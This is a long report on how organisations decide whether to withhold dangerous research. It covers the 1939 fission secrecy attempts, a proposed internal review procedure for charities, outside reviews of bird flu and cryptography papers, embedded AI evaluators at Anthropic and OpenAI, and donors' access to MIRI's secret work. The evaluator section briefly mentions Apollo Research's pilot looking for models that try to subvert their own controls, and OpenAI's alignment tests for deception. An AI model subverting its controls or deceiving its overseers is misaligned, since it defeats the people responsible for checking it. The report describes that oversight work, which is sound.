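Physicists had to decide whether to withhold research in 1939, soon after they learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If the splitting nucleus released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how the physicists tried to keep this work secret.

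On 2 February Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was probably studying whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. He later remembered the letter as firmer, recalling in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if neutrons did emerge and a chain reaction looked possible. Two days after Szilard's letter, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, so Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

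Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea had been "Nuts!" He considered publication basic to scientific morality. But after a long argument with Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Bostrom and his co-authors use the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for this kind of restraint.

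Szilard and his friends sent the physicists in Paris a definite plan at the end of March. Authors would submit papers as usual, so they could prove when they made a discovery, but journals would delay printing them and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan and a group in Washington promised to join. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts. The French refused, and on 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

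Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His group also feared losing credit for the discovery, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They doubted everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news release had led them to believe the Americans had already published the key result. Weart explains that the release described a different and harmless type of neutron emission. Szilard pointed this out the next day, but the French still decided to publish.

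The case only partly fits the model, which assumes that everybody acts for the common good. One group did override the others, but the French were also protecting their credit and funding. Szilard might also have lost a vote on the danger alone. Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb unlikely for many years, if ever, and nobody had seriously considered how to obtain enough uranium-235 or plutonium to make one. Because the mistake was so widespread, a vote would have done little to correct it.

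#### Why the second attempt worked better

Physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war began in September 1939, but most Americans continued. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on producing neptunium, a new element. McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen its relevance to fission. Louis Turner at Princeton had predicted that the same process would lead to another element, later named plutonium, that could fuel a chain reaction, but Szilard had persuaded him to delay his paper. Someone who had read both papers could have seen the danger that the two missed.

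Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and chaired its uranium subcommittee. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing. He usually circulated them to the subcommittee's other five members, then told the editors whether to publish. The scheme was voluntary, and American scientists cooperated fully.

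Breit's scheme needed far fewer people to agree than the 1939 plan had. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the *Physical Review*, so its editor could stop a paper from any laboratory in the country. Breit also didn't need the French to agree, because they had already stopped publishing. He wrote to editors as the representative of a national scientific body, whereas Joliot's group had taken the 1939 plan for a private venture. He told the editors that he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

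But Szilard's group had also offered to protect authors' priority and enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. The war was probably more important than either. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The war also made the committee's job easier, because most physicists soon joined secret projects and had few papers to submit. TIME reported that there was so little new nonsecret research that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Subscribers could therefore tell that American physicists were hiding something, though not what it was.

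Some of the withheld results were very important. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

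### A procedure for one organisation

A charity can apply the same lessons to its own staff, though it can't stop a rival from publishing. It should give the decision to a few people who can see all the related work, so that no researcher can release a result or permanently block it alone. A small organisation could use the following procedure, adjusting the illustrative time limits to suit its work.

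| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Anyone on the staff | Any time before release | The concern and the date |
| Quick check | One colleague from outside the project | Two working days | Whether the result needs a full assessment, and why |
| Assessment | Three people with no stake in the result | Two weeks | Each person's separate estimate |
| Decision | The majority of the three, unless the director overrules them | One week | Reasons, dissent and a date for another look |
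| Appeal | Three people who took no part in the decision | Two weeks | Whether they agree, and why |

#### Flagging a result

Anyone, including the most junior member of staff, should be able to flag a result, because the harm from a missed danger can be irreversible and a needless check takes only a couple of days. A flag should pause release but not block it indefinitely, because that would give every member of staff a veto. In the five-person example, the organisation would then lose 41% of its good results.

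Staff may hesitate to flag anything. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and advocacy groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists several fears that keep researchers quiet about risks: losing funding, having a paper rejected, letting another group publish first while a review drags on, and attracting public criticism. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

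- Researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, likely consequences and use of computing power, and should make it normal to discuss harmful consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier, and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review, and set up a separate process for risky papers.

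The advice to leaders is the most useful for an internal procedure. An early review lets a team change a project before it produces anything dangerous enough to withhold. Praise for withholding reassures staff who worry about their reputation, but leaders should also praise people who make a good case for release, or staff will learn that it is only safe to argue for caution.

A researcher who withholds a paper may lose credit for the discovery, and praise doesn't make up for that. The Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets the author prove later that the paper existed on that date. It also suggests that researchers keep a log of accepted papers whose publication they have delayed, and show it to prospective employers. Szilard had a similar concern in 1939 or 1940, when he proposed extra pay for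 young physicists who gave up publications before they had established a reputation.

#### Assessing it and deciding

Atanda and colleagues propose a screening procedure for RAND in which researchers describe a danger and the organisation's leaders decide what to do about it. If a case is unusually novel, severe or difficult, the leaders can convene a review body of internal and outside experts. This body may recommend full publication, a redacted version, restricted sharing or no release.

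The review body's weakness is that the leaders choose when to convene it and don't have to follow its advice. A director who badly wants to publish, or to hide an awkward result, can choose not to ask for its advice. It would be safer to convene the body automatically whenever the assessors disagree about whether to release a result, or any of them thinks that misuse could be catastrophic.

The second trigger also compensates for a flaw that Atanda and colleagues acknowledge in their scoring system. The lowest likelihood category can include both a 0.01% and a 1% chance of misuse, so two results with the same score can differ a hundredfold in expected harm. A very unlikely catastrophe can end up in the intermediate category, for which the usual remedy is to publish without the sensitive details.

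The assessors should write their estimates separately before they meet. If each has an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. The director may have to answer for the decision and so may need the power to overrule the assessors, but should have to give written reasons. The Partnership on AI offers a good exercise in which assessors imagine regretting publication a year later and explain why, then do the same for a decision not to publish, which many risk checklists don't cover.

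#### Excluding people with a stake

Assessors need to hear from authors, who know the most about their own work, but authors shouldn't vote. US boards that approve research on human subjects already handle this problem. A federal rule, summarised in College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #36 Conflict of Interest and COI Disclosure for IRB Members* (2021), bars board members from reviewing research in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information. Brown University requires members with a conflict to declare it when the board assigns the review, so that someone else can take over, and to leave the room for the vote.

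A charity should apply this rule to anyone whose promotion, funding or reputation depends on the result, including a manager who has promised donors a publication. The rule should also cover people who would benefit if the research were withheld. The Partnership on AI warns that a commercial organisation might claim social responsibility as a pretext for protecting its intellectual property. At a charity, the equivalent might be a colleague with a rival theory, or a director embarrassed by a failed project. If everyone in a small office has a stake, the charity will have to bring in an assessor from another organisation under a confidentiality agreement.

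#### Appeals, records and deadlines

Human-subjects review boards also provide a model for appeals. Under Mid Michigan College's *IRB Appeals*, a researcher who can't agree with the review board can ask for a second review by at least three people whom both sides accept. Their decision goes back to the review board, which takes the final action. An appeal panel for dangerous results would be stronger if its decisions bound everyone below the organisation's governing board.

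Staff should be able to appeal against a decision to release research as well as a decision to withhold it. The organisation must hear any objection to release before it publishes any of the work. An author can appeal against a refusal later, and should be able to appeal again if circumstances change.

For every case, the organisation should record who made the decision, who stepped aside, what each assessor estimated and why the majority chose as it did. Atanda and colleagues recommend keeping such a log and making one official or committee responsible for checking that people follow the process. They also suggest publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics. The log may contain dangerous details, so staff should store those separately and restrict access to them.

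The RAND framework sets deadlines for researchers' forms but not for leaders' decisions. Decisions need deadlines too, because a slow review amounts to a refusal that nobody has to justify, and it may lead researchers to avoid the process. If the assessors miss a deadline, the case should go to the director, who should have to explain the delay to the author. The result should not be released automatically, which would be reckless, or withheld automatically, which would reward delay.

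### Signs that the process is failing

A process that never refuses a release may be a rubber stamp, but a small organisation can't tell this from a few cases. If 5% of the results it assesses are too dangerous to publish, even a perfect process has a 60% chance of refusing none of the first ten, and a 5% chance of refusing none of the first 60. A long run without refusals doesn't prove that the process is a rubber stamp either, since researchers may, for example, be dropping dangerous projects early.

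A process that never leads to a release is just as suspicious. The assessors may have learned that nobody blames them for refusing, or the organisation may be citing safety to hide weak work. Managers can test for either problem by secretly including a few invented cases, some harmless and some dangerous, for which they already know the correct decision.

Other warning signs appear before the totals are available. Assessors might always give the same score as the author, or reviews might begin only after the team has announced a publication date. Nobody might ever step aside for a conflict of interest, even in an office where everyone works on the same few projects. If staff never appeal, they could agree with every decision or think appealing is pointless, and a manager can find out which by asking them privately.

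Missing records are the most serious sign, because without records nobody can check for the other signs. If nobody can find out who decided to release or withhold a result, or why, the organisation should treat the case as undecided and assess it again.

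## What outside reviewers can and cannot guarantee

An internal procedure can correct one person's bad judgement, but the organisation still picks the assessors and keeps the records. For the public to trust a decision it can't check, someone the organisation doesn't employ has to check it. How far the public can rely on that review depends on what the reviewer saw, what they could require of the organisation, who chose them, and whether anything changed afterwards. The best-documented reviews involve journals, government agencies and AI companies, but a nonprofit that withholds research would face the same problems.

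### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups of virologists wrote up experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. More than half of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus hardly ever passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself and sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put an altered H5N1 gene into the 2009 pandemic flu virus and sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

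The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that it appoints, to read the full manuscripts. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and the government announced this advice in December 2011. The board had no power to stop publication. The journals waited voluntarily, and their editors wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

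Nobody found a way in time to share the complete H5N1 papers with only selected people. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws made this hard, and in February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. By the time the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met again at the end of March, partial release was hardly realistic. IBBIS, the Geneva nonprofit that holds Microsoft's restricted data on DNA screening, now runs the kind of access scheme the board had wanted.

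At the March meeting, all 18 voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and they supported publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to endanger public health, that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage cooperation with the countries that supply virus samples. Fouchier had meanwhile made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, contrary to a widespread impression. This was very important for judging the danger, but apparently not everyone who read the first version had understood it.

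Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. He thought the board had heard too much from people with a stake in publication and too little from disinterested experts. NIH had funded both experiments and provided the board's staff, so the complaint was at least plausible. But six members voted against Fouchier's paper after hearing the same speakers, so the agenda can't have made the outcome inevitable.

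The Dutch government had more power than the board. It held that Fouchier's methods counted as sensitive technology under European export rules, and that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research, and at first threatened to publish without a licence. He applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence within days. Erasmus then went to court over the principle. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish, because Erasmus had already received its licence and had no remaining interest in the case.

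*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about ten months after he submitted it. The review delayed publication, made the papers clearer, and pushed the US government to write its first policy on overseeing such research. It didn't settle how dangerous the papers were. The experts reversed their recommendation within about four months, and a third of them still disagreed with the final decision on Fouchier's paper.

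### The NSA as a reviewer of cryptography

NSABB's members had no obvious stake in the bird flu papers, but the NSA had a stake in the cryptography research it reviewed because its work includes breaking codes. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the US Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing his invention. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for a less confrontational way to see research before publication.

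The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most members came from mathematics and computing societies, and one of them was Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. The NSA's general counsel also took part. In February 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review on these terms:

- The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it, and define them as narrowly as it could.
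- Authors would send it their manuscripts before publication.
- The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences.
- Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the agency's advice.

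Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He argued that the NSA had not shown the harm it feared, and that restraints would weaken a field that banks, businesses and ordinary computer users increasingly needed to protect their data. Cryptography also overlaps with much of mathematics and computer science, so it would be hard to confine the restraints to a few papers. He wanted the NSA to do its job by staying ahead of other people's research instead of slowing it down.

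Some authors used the scheme and others ignored it. Its best-known failure came in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle about ciphers that ran quickly in software. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper and Xerox agreed, but the agency couldn't bind anyone else who already had it. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, had received a copy and posted it to an internet newsgroup. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

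Davida's objection about evidence has held up better than any fear that voluntary review would soon become compulsory. Congress never required cryptographers to submit their papers, though the government continued to restrict exports of encryption software. But an author usually couldn't test an objection from the NSA, since the agency's reasons might be classified. The group's answer was an appeal committee, which is the best part of the scheme because the NSA could choose only a minority of its members.

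The scheme also asked the reviewer to look for only one kind of harm. The NSA would notice if a paper might help a foreign government protect its messages, but had less reason to notice what the public would lose if it stayed unpublished. The NSA's reported request to AI companies in 2026 raised the same conflict of interest. A charity that asks a biosecurity expert to review its work could face a milder version, because someone who spends their career thinking about attacks may give too little weight to the scientists who would use the result.

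### US rules for dangerous biology

The US government can't easily stop a scientist from publishing, but it can refuse to pay for the experiment. This gives reviewers of federally funded biology a power that NSABB lacked in 2011.

A White House policy issued in May 2024 divided risky research into two categories. The scientist's institution and the funding agency had to review the first, dual-use research of concern. The second, work expected to create or enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic, also needed review by the agency's parent department before it could receive money. Researchers first judged whether their own projects fell into either category, and each institution appointed its own review committee.

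The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for it to be replaced within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread) in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The replacement came in July 2026, about ten months late.

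As of December 2026, the new policy's funding ban and review duties still depend on federal money, so they leave out several kinds of privately funded nonprofit:

- a laboratory that takes no federal life sciences funding
- a group that designs proteins or genetic sequences on computers and has no federal grant
- a policy institute that uses donations to study how an attack might work
- an AI safety charity with no biological research at all

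Some other laws apply regardless of who funds the research. For example, a privately funded laboratory needs government approval to hold anthrax, Ebola or anything else on the official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. But that requirement doesn't cover a document that describes a new way to make a pathogen. The 2025 order directed officials to plan for research without federal funding, and to propose new laws if they lacked the authority. The July 2026 policy leaves much of this gap in oversight open.

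Even within their scope, such rules have missed a lot. Atanda and colleagues report that few projects went through review because the process was slow and opaque, and that NSABB acknowledged that earlier policies had captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. They also cite Snyder and colleagues, who argue that the government originally meant NSABB to give scientists technical advice on difficult experiments, but seldom consulted it and stopped offering this help after the bird flu dispute. Snyder and colleagues want an independent authority that would give routine advice, let people report incidents without punishment, and reserve penalties for serious cases.

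An authority like that would suit a small charity well. At present, if a charity with no federal grant has an alarming result, nobody in government is responsible for reviewing the result. The charity has to find its own experts, who will then learn the secret and owe their role to the charity.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently let outsiders examine unpublished work far more closely than NSABB or the NSA did. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and assesses the risks they pose. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see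 the evidence and give the public their conclusions.

Anthropic gives METR's reviewers generous terms. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

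#### What METR found

This kind of review can catch errors in a company's evidence, as METR's earlier work shows. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the risk. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including results from METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and kept its original review available so that readers could see what had changed.

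A second review compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company's public risk report stated that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, an outsider couldn't have known that the public wording was more reassuring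 than the company's own analysis.

METR also made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 staff interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

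METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Anthropic removed from the published version more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

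Readers can check the benchmark evidence, which is part of the case. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore compatible with either a modest or a dramatic speed-up. METR also relied on the redacted evidence to reach its conclusion, and Brinsa quotes its admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

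In November the chair of the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. Unlike METR, a legislature can try to compel disclosure.

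#### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

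NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in, but agreed that the access didn't match the promise.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one used only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access.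 Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls during training, testing or use inside the company. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its access, and soon used it. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. Readers who didn't know about the limits could easily find an inconclusive report reassuring.

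#### What evaluators give up for access

Evaluators have to withhold what they learn, so a nonprofit that exists to inform the public ends up keeping a company's secrets. The agreements restrict publication in different ways:

| Agreement | Limits on what the evaluator may publish | What it may say about those limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Companies could redact non-public information or leave without anyone saying so | Whether redactions mattered to its conclusions |
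| METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic can redact narrow categories that it set in advance | Whether each redaction is justified |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models | Whether the limits affected its conclusions |

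The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most harmful restriction for the public. People outside OpenAI can test a released model themselves, but they have no other independent source of information about one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors will therefore know if something is badly wrong, but the public will have to trust them to act on it.

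Evaluators also censor themselves a little. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It let any of them drop out of the pilot silently, challenged redactions only when it considered them fairly important, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These decisions are understandable, and METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour.

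SE Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and isn't independent in the way the law requires of an accountant. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that some of those employees share. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could decline METR's requests. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic also declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The charge of dependence is harder to square with what METR has since published, including its finding that a warning threshold may already have been crossed, but outsiders can't tell whether METR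 has withheld other criticisms.

Every reviewer also adds another way for a secret to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March somebody stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a lot of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A charity should weigh this risk against the benefits of review. In Conjecture's example of 30 people who are each 99% reliable, adding six equally careful reviewers would lower the chance that the secret is kept from 74% to 70%.

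### What a secretive charity could copy

A charity couldn't easily copy the scale of these reviews. METR's autumn assessment took more than half a year of one person's work, before counting the time of the Anthropic staff who answered questions. But most of the useful terms cost very little:

1. **An announcement at the start.** The charity names the reviewer and the question before the work begins, so that neither side can drop an awkward review without anyone noticing.
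2. **A choice of reviewer that the charity doesn't control.** It may reject someone for a security risk or a conflict of interest, but another body proposes the names, as the National Academy of Sciences would have done under the 1981 scheme.
3. **The same access as the internal assessors.** The reviewer sees the result, the log of decisions and any dissent, and can talk to staff without a manager in the room.
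4. **Redactions only in categories fixed beforehand.** "Methods that would let a reader repeat the result" is a reasonable category. "Non-public information" isn't, because it covers everything in the building.
5. **A right to describe the limits.** The reviewer may publish what the charity refused to show or cut from the report, and whether this affected the conclusions.
6. **A complete copy for the board.** The directors receive the unredacted report directly from the reviewer, not through the staff whose work it criticises.

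The fourth term works less well for a charity than for a company. Anthropic wants to hide information that would help competitors build AI faster, and much of that information has little to do with whether its models are dangerous. At a group like MIRI, which withheld ideas because they might speed up AI, the reviewer would mainly be assessing the dangerous ideas themselves and could publish little more than a verdict. The choice of reviewer and the right to describe the limits would therefore matter even more.

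Payment can also create conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce refuse fees from the companies they assess, but their own donors cover their salaries. A small charity may have to ask one of its funders to pay for a review, and that funder may want to hear that its money was well spent. Reviewers should at least disclose who paid them and whether they hope for more work.

### What review can establish

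A reviewer can find out fairly reliably whether an organisation followed its own procedure. Suppose a charity has assessed 200 results and mishandled ten. A reviewer who examines 20 cases at random has a 34% chance of missing all ten, and one who examines 40 has a 10% chance. The reviewer must choose the cases, because a director who chose them could leave out the bad ones. The log must also be complete, because a reviewer cannot sample decisions that staff never recorded.

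Reviewers are also good at catching mistakes that a careful stranger would notice, such as METR's miscounted survey answer or a public statement that is more confident than the private analysis. These mistakes can matter a great deal, and colleagues who already believe the conclusion are less likely to spot them. An organisation that expects a stranger to read its reasoning may take more care with it, though nobody measured that effect in these cases.

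Establishing that the organisation showed the reviewer everything is much harder. Transluce's promise to list refused requests will expose some gaps, but reviewers can't request documents they don't suspect exist. Private conversations with junior staff help because a staff member may mention a project the managers left out. If nobody does, the reviewer can truthfully report finding no sign of missing work, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none.

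A reviewer also can't guarantee that the risk estimate is right. NSABB's members read both bird flu papers in full and still split 12 to 6 over one of them. Brinsa reports that METR's team wasn't unanimous either, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A reviewer provides another opinion, which is most useful if the reviewer doesn't share the organisation's training, friends and assumptions. If a decision depends on how quickly others will rediscover a result, seeing the result may hardly help, because the evidence is in other people's laboratories.

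Reviewers know least about whether secrecy did more good than harm, because they cannot read the papers that other researchers would have written in response to the withheld work. In 2019 a reviewer at MIRI could have confirmed that the secret programme existed, that staff were following the rules and that the theory had problems. Even with full access, the reviewer could not have learned whether someone outside MIRI could have solved those problems.

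## What funders learn from access to unpublished work

Donors to a charity that withholds its research have to decide whether to keep funding work they may never read. A charity reviewer known as Larks explained the difficulty in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced that it would withhold most of its results by default. Larks published a yearly review of AI safety groups that compared each group's output with its budget to help people choose where to give. MIRI had published almost nothing that year, so Larks had little to assess.

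Larks argued that donors who fund people merely because they say their work is vital and must stay secret may be giving money to charlatans, but that refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. MIRI might have had important secrets, but Larks pointed out that it might also have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or been hiding something bad.

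### Whom a donor could trust

Larks considered several ways donors could deal with not seeing the research. They could rely on the researchers' character if the researchers were impeccably moral and the donors understood their moral code, but Larks didn't think this was true of MIRI, or of many other organisations. Donors could also hope that staff would leak evidence of wrongdoing without revealing the dangerous ideas. Leaks might expose a fraud, but not a mistaken theory that staff sincerely believe, because the staff would see no wrongdoing to report.

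The most practical suggestion was that large donors become insiders, read the secret work and check that it deserves support. They could then vouch for it to small donors, or the charity could decide it no longer needed small donors. Larks had seen no sign that MIRI was doing this, but acknowledged that it might be doing so secretly.

Larks had given to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018, because its lack of disclosure made it impossible to donate in good faith. MIRI also had one of the largest budgets in the field and about 18 months of expenses in reserve. When its secret programme failed two years later, Larks's opinion of MIRI hardly changed, because Larks had never given it much credit for work that outsiders couldn't see. This approach protects a donor from charlatans, but if every donor followed it, good secret research would get no money.

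A supporter of MIRI replied in 2019 that secrecy had made less difference than it seemed to. Few outsiders had checked MIRI's research even when it was public, and some of those who did had said they couldn't see why it would work. The supporter trusted MIRI because of its general reasoning about AI and because its annual reports were frank about slow progress. That may be a sound basis for trust for someone who has followed a charity for years, but it is much less useful to a newcomer, who would need a long time to judge whether a group is as thoughtful as its essays suggest.

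### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, was better placed than most donors to become the kind of insider Larks had in mind. It made its grants to MIRI before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Before MIRI closed its research, Open Philanthropy could at least read the papers. It found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up a fairly extensive review of five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best. It then had strong reservations about the research, but gave $500,000 because of other considerations. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years. People who followed MIRI attributed this larger grant partly to MIRI's published theory of logical induction, which had impressed Open Philanthropy.

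Even then, outsiders found the decisions hard to follow. The forum post *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* criticised the criteria for such grants as unclear and contrasted the $3.75 million with prestigious European research grants of about €1.5 million.

#### How the committee set the amounts

From 2019, a committee decided how much funding MIRI should get from Open Philanthropy. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Members reviewed material that several organisations submitted, met to discuss it, and voted on how much of a fixed budget to give each organisation and how much to save for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

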